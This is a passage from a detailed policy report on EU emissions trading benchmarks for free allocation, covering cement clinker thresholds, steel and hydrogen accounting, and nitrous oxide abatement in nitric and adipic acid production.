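A plant running at 49% of its historical output could thus double its allocation by producing slightly more. In *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015) calculated the gain for a plant with a historical output of one million tonnes that would otherwise make 400,000. Making another 100,000 tonnes would bring it to the 50% threshold and earn it about 361,000 more allowances, worth €2.9 million at the 2012 price of €8. Producing the extra clinker would emit 80,000 tonnes of CO2, which would cost €0.64 million to cover.

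That leaves about €2.25 million, or more than €22 for each extra tonne of clinker. The owner could sell the extra clinker at a loss of up to €22 a tonne and still make money overall. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate of about €20 for shipping a tonne of clinker from Alexandria to Rotterdam. At today's carbon prices, the reward for crossing the threshold would be about nine times as large.

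Plants first had a reason to respond to the thresholds in 2012, because that year's output determined their allocation for 2013. Branger and colleagues studied 246 clinker plants in 26 countries to find out whether plants responded. Output figures for single plants are confidential, so they estimated output from each plant's published emissions, which works for clinker because emissions per tonne had barely changed since 2005. They then used a statistical model of earlier years to estimate what each plant would have made in 2012 without the thresholds, given national cement consumption, the economy, and the plant's size, carbon intensity and access to the coast. They ran the model 10,000 times to see how uncertain the results were.

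The evidence was strongest in countries where cement consumption had fallen by more than 30% since 2007, among them Spain, Greece, Italy and Portugal. Many plants there operated just above 25% or 50% of their historical output in 2012. The model's estimates without the thresholds showed no such bunching. By those estimates, the thresholds should have reduced the allocations of 50 plants in these countries, but they reduced only 20.

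Across Europe, the thresholds led plants to make an estimated 6.4 million tonnes (plausible range 2.3 to 10.2 million) of unneeded clinker, about 5% of total output. This added about 5.8 million tonnes of CO2. Output was 28% higher than it would otherwise have been in Spain and 56% higher in Greece. In countries with stronger demand, the model showed no clear effect on total output.

Companies had several ways to reach a threshold. Managers in an earlier interview study said they moved production between plants to keep as many as possible above the threshold. One company in Portugal raised output at one plant from 34% to 64% of its historical level, while output at its other two fell from 55% to 51% and from 71% to 60%. Other firms exported clinker or put more of it into their cement. The clinker content of Spanish cement rose from 76% in 2011 to 82% in 2012.

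Net clinker exports from the low-demand countries more than tripled in a year, from 1.9 to 6.2 million tonnes. But plants with weak local demand would have exported more anyway, and the model attributes only 1.6 million tonnes of the 2012 total to the thresholds. The study's main weakness is that every total depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. The study also assumes that the allocation rules did not affect how much cement Europeans bought or what they paid. The tonnage is therefore uncertain, but the bunching at the thresholds, the interviews and the shifts within companies together make it hard to doubt that plants adjusted their output to the thresholds.

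The thresholds also saved few allowances, as the study's comparison of four cases shows:

| Rule, applied to conditions in 2012 | Free allowances for clinker plants (millions) |
|---|---|
| No thresholds | 144.5 |
| Thresholds, if no plant had changed its output | 123.2 |
| Thresholds, as plants actually responded | 138.1 |
| Allocation in proportion to actual output | 98.2 |

The thresholds should have saved 21.3 million allowances but saved 6.4 million. Allocating allowances in proportion to actual output would have saved 46.3 million, without giving any plant a threshold to aim for.

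The surplus also appeared in later data. Eichhammer, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2018), in *Impacts of the Allocation Mechanism Under the Third Phase of the European Emission Trading Scheme*, compared free allocation with emissions in 18 industries. Cement was one of only three in which allocation covered a larger share of emissions in 2013 than in 2008, because emissions had fallen faster than allocation. The fall in emissions was not a sign of cleaner production. Eichhammer and colleagues point out that running several kilns at part load is less efficient than closing one and running another at full capacity. An article in the trade magazine Global Cement, with calculations by the campaign group Sandbag, called the loophole "a de facto production subsidy" for clinker.

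In 2021, the current 15% rule replaced the thresholds. Once a plant's two-year average output differs from its historical level by 15%, its allocation changes in proportion. A plant running at 55% of its historical output used to keep its whole allocation and now gets 55% of it. There is still a smaller step, because a plant averaging 86% keeps its whole allocation while one averaging 84% loses 16%. But half-idle plants, which caused most of the trouble in 2012, can no longer gain a large number of allowances by raising output slightly.

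### Cleaner clinker, or less clinker

Branger and colleagues warned that tying allocation closely to output weakens the effect of the carbon price on cement prices, so builders have less reason to use less cement or choose another material. It also weakens cement makers' incentive to use one of the simplest ways to cut emissions, replacing some of the clinker in cement with materials such as blast furnace slag, fly ash from coal power stations or ground limestone.

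Suppose a company makes one million tonnes of cement a year with 75% clinker, from a kiln at the 2016/2017 median of 0.816 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. It then cuts the clinker share to 60%, so it makes 150,000 tonnes less clinker. Emissions fall by 122,400 tonnes, which is worth €8.9 million at €73 a tonne. But clinker output has dropped by 20%, enough to trigger the 15% rule, and at the 2026–2030 benchmark the company loses 98,400 free allowances. Its net gain is 24,000 allowances, or €1.8 million. If the company had cut the same 122,400 tonnes by improving the kiln, it would have kept the full €8.9 million.

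The carbon reward for using less clinker is smaller for cleaner kilns, and it is zero for a kiln whose intensity equals the benchmark of 0.656. The company may still save money on fuel, and the problem will fade as CBAM replaces free allocation.

A benchmark per tonne of cement would reward the new recipe, but a company could then close its kiln, buy clinker from abroad, grind it, and still collect free allowances for the cement. Economists call this choice between two flawed benchmarks the clinker-cement paradox. California's carbon market avoids much of this problem, as Branger and colleagues describe, by counting the clinker that a plant makes itself plus a matching share of the limestone and gypsum that go into the cement. A plant that uses 800,000 tonnes of its own clinker and 150,000 tonnes of these minerals gets credit for 950,000 tonnes. If it changes to 700,000 tonnes of clinker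 and 250,000 tonnes of minerals, its credit stays the same. A plant that buys all its clinker gets no credit.

The EU took a narrower step in 2024, when it opened the grey and white clinker benchmarks to alternative hydraulic binders, which harden when mixed with water and can replace clinker. A producer of such a binder now gets as many free allowances per tonne as a clinker producer. If it made a million tonnes and emitted 0.3 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of binder, it would have a surplus of 356,000 allowances, worth €26 million. A company that mixes ordinary clinker with slag or limestone still gets allowances only for the clinker.

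During the consultation on the new values, the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2026) objected that the grey clinker benchmark still does not reflect existing cleaner technologies, and so favours established producers and outdated processes. The 2021/2022 data support the first part of that complaint. If the best tenth still had about 19 members, a single plant with almost no emissions would have lowered its average by nearly 0.04. The average fell by only 0.033 from 2016/2017, so very clean binders had evidently not entered the ranking. The same 2024 amendment opened the sintered ore benchmark to other forms of prepared iron ore, and the average of its best tenth dropped from 0.163 to 0.024.

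## Steel and hydrogen: how plant boundaries and electricity use changed the benchmark

Cement plants were easy to compare because nearly all do the same work on site. Steelworks send gas, heat and molten iron to neighbouring plants, and some run mainly on electricity generated elsewhere. A steel plant's emission intensity therefore depends on which of these flows the rules include.

### Hot metal from blast furnaces

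Producers of hot metal, the molten iron from blast furnaces, get more free allowances than producers of any other product. In the preliminary figures for 2021, they received about 110 million, enough to cover 85% of the emissions under the benchmark.

| | 2013–2020 | 2021–2025 | 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10% average used for the revision | – | 1.331 | 1.360 |
| Benchmark value (allowances per tonne) | 1.328 | 1.288 | 1.248 |

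The benchmark for hot metal fell twice, although the best plants got slightly worse. For the first revision, lawmakers had fixed the cut at 0.2% a year whatever the data showed. This would have shielded steelmakers from a larger cut if the best furnaces had improved. They had not, so the ordinary minimum would have given the same 3% cut. For 2026–2030, extending the trend would have raised the benchmark to about 1.374, but the law requires a cut of at least 6% from 1.328, which gives 1.248.

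Even a plant that matches the 2021/2022 average of the best tenth is now 0.112 allowances short per tonne of iron, which costs about €8 at €73 per allowance. A plant at the 2016/2017 median of 1.443 is 0.195 allowances short, which costs about €14. A source at a blast furnace mill complained that the new values offered steelmakers no relief, according to Kallanish's *European Commission publishes delayed, lower ferrous ETS benchmarks*.

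The European Commission did not explain in the 2026 Regulation why the average rose. The first revision used data from 25 plants, so the best tenth was only two or three plants. If it was three, an increase of 0.09 at one of them would have been enough to cause the rise.

The benchmark also depends on which plants are included. It counts tonnes of liquid iron leaving the blast furnace, but the emissions it covers include later steps, up to the casting of steel. A works that sells some of its liquid iron therefore avoids part of those later emissions and looks cleaner than it is, while one that buys iron looks dirtier. The European Commission could not separate these flows in the reported data, so it left three of the 28 plants out of the first revision and excluded such plants again in the second.

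### Who gets allowances for waste gases

A blast furnace gives off gas that is rich in carbon monoxide, which a nearby power station or boiler can burn as fuel. Burning it typically emits around 260 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, compared with 56.1 for natural gas. Attributing all of that CO2 to the steelworks would give it no credit for supplying useful fuel, but attributing it all to the power station would make the steelworks' emissions look far too low.

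To split the emissions, the Commission deducts 37.4 tonnes for each terajoule of gas that leaves the steelworks. This is the 56.1 tonnes that natural gas would have emitted, multiplied by 0.667 because waste gas burns less efficiently. The remaining emissions, about 223 tonnes in this example, count towards hot metal. Where a benchmark covers the plant that burns the gas, the Commission assigns that plant a separate amount based on the fuel benchmark, 48.0 tonnes per terajoule in the first revision and 36.5 in the second.

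A plant that burns the gas for heat can get extra free allowances under the heat or fuel benchmark. A power station gets none, because the Directive rules out free allowances for most electricity and the Commission decided that the share already in the hot metal benchmark was enough. The power station still has to surrender allowances for all 260 tonnes, so the station and the steelworks must agree on who pays for them.

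Ranking steelworks under this accounting required data on how they treated waste gases, exported heat and produced electricity. The Commission lacked usable data, so it calculated the benchmark of 1.328 by multiplying typical energy flows from the EU's reference document by standard emission factors.

The Swedish steelmaker SSAB and the power company Lulekraft argued in court that the law required the benchmark to be the average of the best real plants. They said the Commission had overestimated how well furnaces performed and had deducted too much for the difference between waste gas and natural gas. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected their case in the *Borealis Judgment* (2016). The judges gave the Commission wide discretion over complex technical choices and would have intervened only if the result was "manifestly inappropriate". They accepted the use of reference documents where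 plant data were missing or did not follow the method.

The Court found the 1.328 benchmark lawful but did not recalculate it, so the ruling does not show that the figure was accurate. Carbon Market Watch's *EU’s highest court rebuffs industry claim for more pollution freebies* (2016) described the case as part of a long campaign by steel companies for special treatment of waste gases. That October, the Court of Justice of the EU (2016) decided a case in which a Finnish court had also asked about the hot metal benchmark. In July 2017 the Court also rejected a challenge by ArcelorMittal (case C-80/16). The 2026 revision still starts from 1.328.

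### Steel made by direct reduction

A blast furnace uses coke to remove the oxygen from iron ore. Direct reduction uses natural gas or hydrogen instead and does not melt the ore. An electric furnace then melts the product, called sponge iron. Until 2025 the hot metal benchmark covered only liquid iron from blast furnaces. An owner who switched to direct reduction had to rely on the fallback rules, which give fewer allowances to a plant that burns less fuel and emits less.

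*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/873* added sponge iron to the hot metal benchmark so that both ways of making iron would be treated equally. Existing plants benefit from this change starting in 2026. The regulation also took steel made from sponge iron out of the electric arc furnace benchmarks, to avoid giving allowances twice.

Suppose a blast furnace emits 1.443 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of iron and a direct reduction plant running on natural gas emits 0.5. Suppose too that the fallback rules would have given the new plant allowances for all its emissions. Before the reduction for CBAM, the owner's position per tonne of iron would be:

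| | Blast furnace | Direct reduction | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition, benchmark 1.288 | buys 0.155 (€11) | buys none | €11 |
| New definition, benchmark 1.248 | buys 0.195 (€14) | sells 0.748 (€55) | €69 |

The owner now keeps the full financial benefit of cutting emissions, most of which would have been lost under the old definition. The gain will stay at €69 as CBAM reduces free allocation, because both plants lose the same number of allowances. But more of it will come from costs the new plant avoids, and less from allowances it can sell. In 2030 each plant would get 0.643 free allowances per tonne, leaving the new plant only 0.143 to sell.

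Sponge iron now earns allowances under the benchmark, but the Directive bars the Commission from including it in the top-10% average for 2026–2030. In a ranking this small, one very clean plant would lower the average considerably. Suppose the best tenth contained three plants, and a hydrogen-based plant emitting 0.1 tonnes per tonne of iron replaced one emitting 1.360. The average would drop to 0.94 and the benchmark to about 0.774. At their 2016/2017 output of roughly 86 million tonnes a year, hot metal producers would lose about 41 million free allowances a year, before the reduction for CBAM.

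Carbon Market Watch's *Implementing act updating benchmark values for free allocation of emission allowances* (2026) objects that this exemption, like the grey clinker benchmark, favours established producers. In this example, the exemption makes old furnaces cheaper to run by about €35 per tonne of iron, but it also gives new plants €35 more per tonne, so it does not narrow their advantage over old ones. The cost falls on governments, which have fewer allowances to auction, and on companies in other industries if free allowances run short.

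The Commission treated iron ore differently. Blast furnaces need fine ore in larger pieces, which producers make by sintering it (heating it until it sticks together) or forming it into pellets. A dispute over whether pellets count as a substitute for sintered ore had reached the Court of Justice of the EU (2025). When the 2024 regulation opened the sintered ore benchmark to other kinds of prepared ore, the Commission included them in the ranking, and the benchmark fell from 0.157 to 0.086 allowances per tonne, the lowest the law allowed. A sinter plant making a million tonnes a year loses 71,000 free allowances, worth about €5 million, whereas new competition left the allocation for blast furnaces unchanged.

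### Counting electricity in the ranking

Electric arc furnaces use electricity to melt mostly scrap, and many also burn natural gas to speed up the melting. As with mineral wool, the ranking includes indirect emissions, which come from generating the electricity a plant buys. This prevents a furnace from moving up just by replacing gas with electricity. The Commission uses this method for 14 products, including two kinds of steel from electric arc furnaces, refinery products, ammonia and hydrogen.

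The ranking then depends on how much CO2 the Commission assigns to each megawatt-hour. Ecofys used 0.465 tonnes for mineral wool in 2009. In the 2026 Regulation, the European Commission gives an EU average of 0.300 for electricity production. It does not say which figure it used for purchased electricity, but 0.300 is the likeliest. Here are two hypothetical furnaces, with all figures per tonne of steel:

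| | Furnace D | Furnace E |
|---|---|---|
| On-site emissions (tonnes of CO2) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Electricity (megawatt-hours) | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Total at 0.465 tonnes per megawatt-hour | 0.292 | 0.286 |
| Total at 0.300 tonnes per megawatt-hour | 0.206 | 0.220 |

Furnace E ranks higher with the older figure, and Furnace D ranks higher with the newer one. Both also appear to improve by 0.06 to 0.09 tonnes, although neither owner has changed anything.

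Cleaner power stations may therefore explain much of the progress in the real ranking. For ordinary steel from electric arc furnaces, the starting value was 0.283, and the average of the best tenth was 0.209 in 2016/2017 and 0.130 in 2021/2022. If a furnace uses half a megawatt-hour per tonne, the change in the emission factor for electricity from 0.465 to 0.300 would account for about 0.08 of the 0.153 fall.

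### Allowances for electricity

Until 2025, indirect emissions affected the ranking but earned no free allowances, because each plant got only the on-site share of its benchmark amount. For ordinary steel from electric arc furnaces, that share averaged about a quarter. These plants made roughly 38 million tonnes a year and were due about 2.05 million allowances in 2021, or 0.053 per tonne, compared with a benchmark of 0.215.

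The 2024 regulation abolished this deduction from 2026. The benchmark for this steel fell by a third, to 0.142 allowances per tonne, but a furnace now gets the full amount. Before the reduction for CBAM, that is more than 2.5 times as many free allowances per tonne as it used to get. These furnaces emit on average about 0.06 tonnes on site per tonne of steel, so a typical owner has allowances to sell and will still have some in 2030, when the CBAM reduction leaves 0.073 allowances per tonne.

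The Commission changed the rule because the old one discouraged electrification. An owner who replaced a gas burner with an electric heater reduced the plant's on-site share of emissions and lost free allowances. Now the allocation stays the same after the switch. The change also benefits owners whose furnaces were already electric.

Once the deduction was gone, the Commission had to decide whether to keep indirect emissions in the ranking. It kept them, and in May 2026 it estimated that this would raise the value of free allocation by around €4 billion over 2026–2030, or about 55 million allowances at €73 each. It again gave electrification as the reason. The Regulation also gives a technical reason, which is comparability with earlier revisions. The starting values include emissions from electricity, so comparing them with on-site emissions alone would show a large improvement that never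 happened. For example, the value for ordinary steel from electric arc furnaces would seem to have fallen from 0.283 to about 0.06.

The steel furnaces probably gained nothing from the 2026 decision itself. Both of their benchmarks are at the 50% limit, as are those for iron casting and mineral wool. With the same starting values, leaving out electricity could not have lowered them further. The €4 billion must therefore go to other products on the list, but the Commission's announcement does not include a breakdown by product.

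Power companies pass the cost of their allowances on in electricity prices, and governments may compensate heavy industry for that cost. Carbon Market Watch objects that some companies could receive both this compensation and free allowances for the same electricity. The group also argues that the compensation is already too generous, because its formula considers only power stations that burn fossil fuels.

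The Commission anticipated this problem in the 2024 regulation, writing that compensation should not cover indirect costs already covered by free allocation. But this statement is in the preamble, and the regulation contains no formula for the deduction. Whether companies are paid twice depends on how state aid rules, and the governments that pay the aid, treat free allowances.

### Why the hydrogen benchmark rose

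Most plants under the hydrogen benchmark make hydrogen from fossil fuels, and the median plant emitted 9.32 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of hydrogen in 2016/2017. The benchmark started at 8.85, fell to 6.84 for 2021–2025 and rose to 7.98 for 2026–2030.

In the first revision, the law tied hydrogen to refineries, which also make it. Refineries had a cut of 22.7%, so hydrogen did too. Lawmakers ended this link in 2023, and the second revision used hydrogen's own top-10% average. That average had doubled, from 4.09 in 2016/2017 to 8.24 in 2021/2022. Both changes were necessary for the increase:

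| Basis for the 2026–2030 value | Result |
|---|---|
| Same percentage cut as refineries | 6.96 |
| Hydrogen's own average, if still 4.09 | 4.43 |
| Hydrogen's own average of 8.24 (actual) | 7.98 |

The 2026 Regulation does not explain why the average doubled. The best plants probably did not become half as efficient in five years. The best tenth was only four or five plants in the first revision, and the Commission left out plants whose exchanges of half-finished products it could not work out. Excluding a few very clean plants could have raised the average considerably.

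A new way of counting carbon monoxide may also have contributed. Some plants sell hydrogen mixed with carbon monoxide, so they ship out carbon that a producer of pure hydrogen would release as CO2. The 2024 regulation adds this carbon to the plant's emissions and credits the plant with the extra hydrogen it could have made from the gas. For example, a plant that emits 4.09 tonnes of CO2 and sells 4.5 tonnes of carbon monoxide per tonne of hydrogen has an intensity of about 8.2 under the new method, almost exactly the new average. But earlier rules also adjusted for such mixtures, though differently, so the real effect may have been much smaller than this example suggests.

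Changes in accounting for heat cannot explain the doubling. In the first revision, the Commission deducted 53.3 tonnes of CO2 for each terajoule of heat that a plant exported. In the second, it deducted only 40.5, which raised the emissions attributed to heat exporters. For this change to add 4.15 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of hydrogen, a plant would have to export more than 300 gigajoules of heat per tonne, over twice the energy in the hydrogen.

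The 2024 regulation also extended the benchmark to hydrogen made by splitting water with electricity, except where the hydrogen is a by-product. Many of these plants would have been missing from the ranking because the Commission did not use 2021/2022 data from installations that joined the carbon market only in 2024. Including them would probably not have lowered the average, because making a tonne of hydrogen this way takes about 50 megawatt-hours, which means 15 tonnes of indirect emissions at 0.300 tonnes per megawatt-hour. But such a plant emits almost nothing on site and gets 7.98 free allowances per tonne of hydrogen, worth about €580 before the reduction for CBAM. The higher benchmark therefore helps producers who would rank near the bottom.

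### Why the soda ash benchmark rose

Soda ash is a raw material for glass and detergents. Its benchmark rose by almost half, from 0.753 to 1.122, even though the average of the best tenth of installations improved from 0.789 to 0.748. The usual formula would have cut the benchmark by 6%, to 0.707, but the Commission then added about 0.415 to that figure.

This addition follows from lawmakers changing the Directive's definition of emissions in 2023. The old definition covered releases into the atmosphere. Soda ash makers heat limestone to release CO2 and then bind part of it into their product. The Commission now includes what it calls "intermediary emissions" in the benchmark. It does not state the amount it added, but 0.415 tonnes is exactly the CO2 bound in a tonne of soda ash.

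The Commission made the addition after applying the reduction rate. It had already revised the soda ash value for 2025 because of the new definition. It settled the 2026–2030 figure late. Argus' *EU ETS benchmarks largely unchanged in latest update* (2026) reported in April that the draft value had just risen by 15.6%, so the previous draft value was about 0.97.

At the industry's 2016/2017 output of about 7.6 million tonnes a year, the addition comes to about 3.2 million allowances annually. Plants also have to report the extra CO2 and will presumably need allowances for it, so most of the addition is probably not a windfall.

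## Nitric and adipic acid: when plants improved faster than the benchmark could fall

In steel and hydrogen, a plant's rank depended partly on which emissions the rules assigned to it. Nitric acid, used mainly for fertiliser, and adipic acid, a raw material for nylon, are simpler cases. Their producers cut emissions by more than 90% at their own plants without changing the product. These cuts were so deep that both benchmarks have fallen by the legal maximum at each revision but are still far above what the best plants emit.

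### How the plants emit nitrous oxide and destroy it

Nitric and adipic acid production both emit nitrous oxide (N2O). The EU counted a tonne of N2O as 298 tonnes of CO2 in 2013–2020, and newer estimates are around 270. To make nitric acid, producers burn ammonia over a platinum catalyst. Most of the ammonia becomes nitrogen monoxide, which they turn into acid, but a little becomes N2O, as Emerson's *Improving emissions monitoring in nitric acid plants* explains. A typical plant without controls emits 6 to 9 kg of N2O per tonne of acid, according to the Nitric Acid Climate Action Group's *Nitrous oxide emissions from nitric acid production*. At 7 kg, that is equivalent to about 2.1 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of acid, more than twice what a typical kiln emits per tonne of cement clinker.

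A suitable catalyst breaks N2O down into nitrogen and oxygen. Operators can put one in the reaction chamber, just after the platinum, or treat the waste gas at the end of the process. Scholz and Nickel (2022), in *Handbook on N2O Mitigation Experience in Germany/Europe*, describe a plant near Cologne that did both. The first catalyst cut the N2O in its waste gas from 2,000–2,800 milligrams per cubic metre to about 450. An upgrade and a second unit then cut it to about 50.

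Adipic acid producers use nitric acid as an ingredient, and the reaction creates far more N2O than making nitric acid does. Scholz and Nickel's figures imply about 93 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of adipic acid without controls. Operators can burn the N2O with methane, pass it over a catalyst or turn it back into nitric acid. The chemical company LANXESS had a unit in Krefeld that destroyed nearly all the N2O while running, but it ran only 85–90% of the time. At 90%, about 9 tonnes of CO2 equivalent would still escape per tonne of adipic acid. LANXESS closed most of this gap with a second unit, which cost about €10 million.

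### A benchmark above the industry's average

The first nitric acid benchmark came from an industry study of 90 plants. Some participants argued for leaving out plants with an older control system that removed N2O only as a side effect. Without these plants, the best tenth averaged 0.36 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of acid. The Commission chose a stricter value, 0.302.

Only five plants made adipic acid, and the industry association did not release figures for each one. The Commission's consultants proposed a benchmark of 5.6, based on technical literature and national emissions data, but the Commission set it at 2.79. The Commission later listed this benchmark among those based on plant data, so it had probably obtained better figures by then.

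The table combines the European Commission's data for the first revision with values from its 2026 Regulation. Intensities and benchmarks are per tonne of acid.

| | Nitric acid | Adipic acid |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the first revision | 57 | 5 |
| Benchmark, 2013–2020 | 0.302 | 2.79 |
| Top-10% average, 2016/2017 | 0.038 | 0.32 |
| Median, 2016/2017 | 0.184 | 0.76 |
| Average weighted by output, 2016/2017 | 0.205 | 1.14 |
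| Benchmark, 2021–2025 | 0.230 | 2.12 |
| Top-10% average, 2021/2022 | 0.015 | 0.34 |
| Benchmark, 2026–2030 | 0.151 | 1.40 |

Without legal limits, the revision formula would have produced negative benchmarks. The best nitric acid plants had improved by 87% in nine years, and extending that trend to 15 years would have given a cut of 146%. The Commission therefore applied the largest cuts allowed, 24% and then 50%.

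The 2021–2025 benchmark for nitric acid was six times the average of the best tenth of installations. It was also above the output-weighted average of 0.205 (the industry's total emissions divided by its total output), so the industry as a whole was due more free allowances than it needed. Its preliminary allocation for 2021 was 4.61 million allowances, compared with average emissions of 4.30 million tonnes in 2016/2017.

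The allocation and emissions figures are based on output from different years. Dividing the allocation by the benchmark gives about 20.1 million tonnes of acid, while the emissions correspond to about 21.0 million. If both figures were based on 21.0 million tonnes, the surplus would be about 520,000 allowances instead of 318,000.

The adipic acid plants were due 1.47 million allowances, compared with emissions of 0.86 million tonnes. The surplus of 611,000 is worth about €45 million a year at €73 per allowance. Here, too, the allocation is based on a lower output than the emissions figure, about 0.69 million tonnes against 0.75 million. The emissions were also unusually high. *Mitigation potentials for emissions of nitrous oxide from chemical industry* (Jörß, Ludig and Schneider, 2023) shows the EU's N2O emissions from adipic acid tripling in 2017 and falling back in 2018. The usual surplus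 was therefore probably larger.

Later data from the EU's emissions registry also show a surplus. Carbon Market Watch's *Bad chemistry* (2026) calculates that chemical plants in Ludwigshafen, nearly all of them owned by BASF, have received 2.8 million more free allowances since 2021 than they needed. Adipic acid was the largest cause, closely followed by other basic organic chemicals. The group counted only installations classified as chemical, so the figure may be too high if some of the site's heat comes from a power station in another category.

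### What made operators install the equipment

Destroying N2O does not improve the acid, so operators need an outside reason to do it. The EU carbon market has covered both acids in all member states since 2013, but most of the reductions came earlier, as the figures compiled by Jörß and colleagues show:

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitric acid (kg of N2O per tonne, 17 countries) | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
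| Adipic acid (thousand tonnes of N2O) | 193.1 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Caprolactam (thousand tonnes of N2O) | 5.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

About three quarters of the fall in nitric acid's emission intensity between 2005 and 2020 had happened by 2010, as had 98% of the fall in adipic acid's emissions since 1990. Operators first paid a carbon price in 2013, so the price cannot have directly caused these reductions.

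Environmental permits explain some of the reductions. A 1996 EU directive required large plants to use the best available techniques, and gave existing plants until October 2007 to comply. Scholz and Nickel found that many authorities did not enforce this deadline for N2O. But the Cologne plant installed its first catalyst in 2007 because its permit set a limit from January 2008, and that catalyst achieved most of the plant's reduction. For adipic acid, the first big drop in emissions came in the late 1990s, before any carbon market existed. LANXESS's first unit, from 1994, was mainly meant to meet limits on other nitrogen oxides, but a voluntary climate pledge by the German chemical industry led the company to choose equipment that also destroyed N2O.

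Offset credits were a second cause. From 2008 to 2012, the Kyoto Protocol's Joint Implementation scheme let operators earn a credit for each tonne of CO2 equivalent they cut below a baseline and sell the credit to companies in the carbon market. The scheme had 44 N2O projects at nitric and adipic acid plants in the EU. One was in Köping, Sweden, where the fertiliser company Yara (2012) reported that the project's only purpose was to reduce N2O. LANXESS earned 3.2 million credits after adding its second unit, so a price of just over €3 per credit would have covered the unit's cost.

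N2O projects received about 57 million credits, or around 11 million a year. By 2010, yearly emissions from the two acids were almost 40 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent lower than in 2005. Credits covered less than a third of that reduction, but the projects may have caused more of it, because strict baselines left some of their cuts uncredited. France, for example, calculated credits from a baseline of at most 2.5 kg of N2O per tonne of nitric acid, so an operator who cut emissions from 7 kg to 0.5 kg earned credits for only 2 of the 6.5 kg.

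The prospect of joining the carbon market may also have encouraged investment. Eichhammer and colleagues note that companies were discussing the future benchmarks from about 2008, and conclude that this contributed to the change in nitric acid. They relied largely on information from the fertiliser industry's association and could not separate this effect from the effects of permits and credits. Several countries also brought nitric acid into the market before 2013, as Turkey's Directorate of Climate Change (2024) notes in a training course.

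Scholz and Nickel attribute significant abatement to offset credits and emissions trading together. This is plausible for the years after 2007, but it does not explain the first drop in adipic acid emissions. They acknowledge that the permit deadline fell too close to the start of the credits to measure the effect of permits conclusively.

Production of caprolactam, another raw material for nylon, also releases N2O, but the EU has never included it in the carbon market and has no other effective policy for it. Emissions in 2020 were only slightly below the 1990 level, although German plants had almost eliminated theirs. Most producers therefore did not use abatement technology just because it was available.

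The carbon price probably matters more for keeping the abatement equipment running. Jörß and colleagues estimate that American adipic acid plants emit about 40 kg of N2O per tonne of acid, compared with about 4 kg in Italy, apparently because the American plants operate their equipment poorly. In the EU, operators must surrender allowances for every tonne they emit.

### How one plant could lower its own benchmark

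With five adipic acid plants, the best tenth is at most one plant, so the top-10% average is that plant's own emission intensity. For 2026–2030, the revision formula becomes:

Benchmark = 2.79 − 20/14 × (2.79 − best plant's intensity)

As with white clinker, the best plant eventually loses more free allowances than it saves by cutting emissions. This continues until the benchmark reaches the legal minimum of 1.40, when the best plant's intensity is about 1.81.

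Suppose the best plant makes 100,000 tonnes of adipic acid a year and remains the best whatever its owner does:

| Best plant's intensity | Benchmark | Emissions (tonnes) | Free allowances | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 2.52 | 260,000 | 252,000 | 8,000 to buy |
| 2.00 | 1.66 | 200,000 | 166,000 | 34,000 to buy |
| 1.81 | 1.40 | 181,000 | 140,000 | 41,000 to buy |
| 1.00 | 1.40 | 100,000 | 140,000 | 40,000 to sell |
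| 0.34 | 1.40 | 34,000 | 140,000 | 106,000 to sell |

An owner who cuts the plant's intensity from 2.60 to 1.81 avoids 79,000 tonnes of emissions a year but has to buy 33,000 more allowances. Once the plant's intensity is below 1.81, the benchmark stops falling and the owner keeps the full benefit of each further cut. The owner buys fewer allowances than at 2.60 only if intensity falls below about 1.48.

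The delay until the next revision softens the effect. Using the plant's current intensity instead of extending the trend would also soften it, but the owner would still lose one free allowance for each one saved.

In practice, the plants were already far below the level where this problem occurs. The best one averaged 0.34 in 2021/2022 and could have emitted five times as much without changing the benchmark. The bound gives the industry its surplus and also removes the penalty for improving.

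### Whether the bound is worth its cost

The main argument for the bound is that it makes rewards predictable. An owner considering new equipment can work out the lowest benchmark the law allows for the next period, however quickly competitors improve. The bound also protects ordinary plants from a sudden loss. If the Commission had set the 2021–2025 benchmark for nitric acid at 0.038, the average of the best tenth, the median plant would have been short by 0.146 allowances per tonne of acid, at a cost of nearly €11.

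The argument against limiting how fast the benchmarks can fall is that it creates a surplus. Under the 2021–2025 benchmarks, nitric and adipic acid plants together received about 5.1 million more allowances a year than they would have if each benchmark had equalled the average of the best tenth. At €73 each, the extra allowances are worth around €370 million a year. Allowances beyond a plant's emissions do not offset any carbon cost, so they are not needed to prevent carbon leakage.

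Some owners were also rewarded twice for much the same equipment. The Cologne plant earned about 684,000 offset credits by 2012 and then had a surplus of about 914,000 free allowances from 2013 to 2020.

Governments could foresee the surplus. When the UK government planned to bring nitric acid into the market early, it chose a benchmark of 1.5 kg of N2O per tonne while expecting plants to average 0.42 kg by the end of 2012. In a 2011 impact assessment, it valued the surplus UK industry would receive in Phase 3 at £17.3 million.

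For these two acids, the case against the bound is stronger. Lawmakers introduced it in 2018, after nearly all the reductions had been made, so it cannot have motivated those reductions. Owners would also have had a reason to keep their equipment running without any surplus, because they must surrender an allowance for each tonne they emit either way. The bound may still encourage early investment in industries where cutting emissions is expensive and has barely begun, since owners there have now seen that lawmakers let early movers keep part of the reward.

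Nitric acid producers' surplus of free allowances should disappear by 2030, because CBAM will reduce their free allocation from 0.147 allowances per tonne of acid in 2026 to 0.078 in 2030. In 2020, plants emitted an average of about 0.14 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of acid. CBAM does not yet cover adipic acid, so its producers will keep receiving 1.40 allowances per tonne, four times what the best plant emits.

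## Paper, heat and fuel: rankings led by plants that burn biomass, and the dispute of 2026

Nitric and adipic acid plants reached the top of their rankings by destroying a gas they used to release. Many of the top-ranked paper mills and heat producers burn wood, and the EU counts the resulting CO2 as zero.

### Why wood counts as zero

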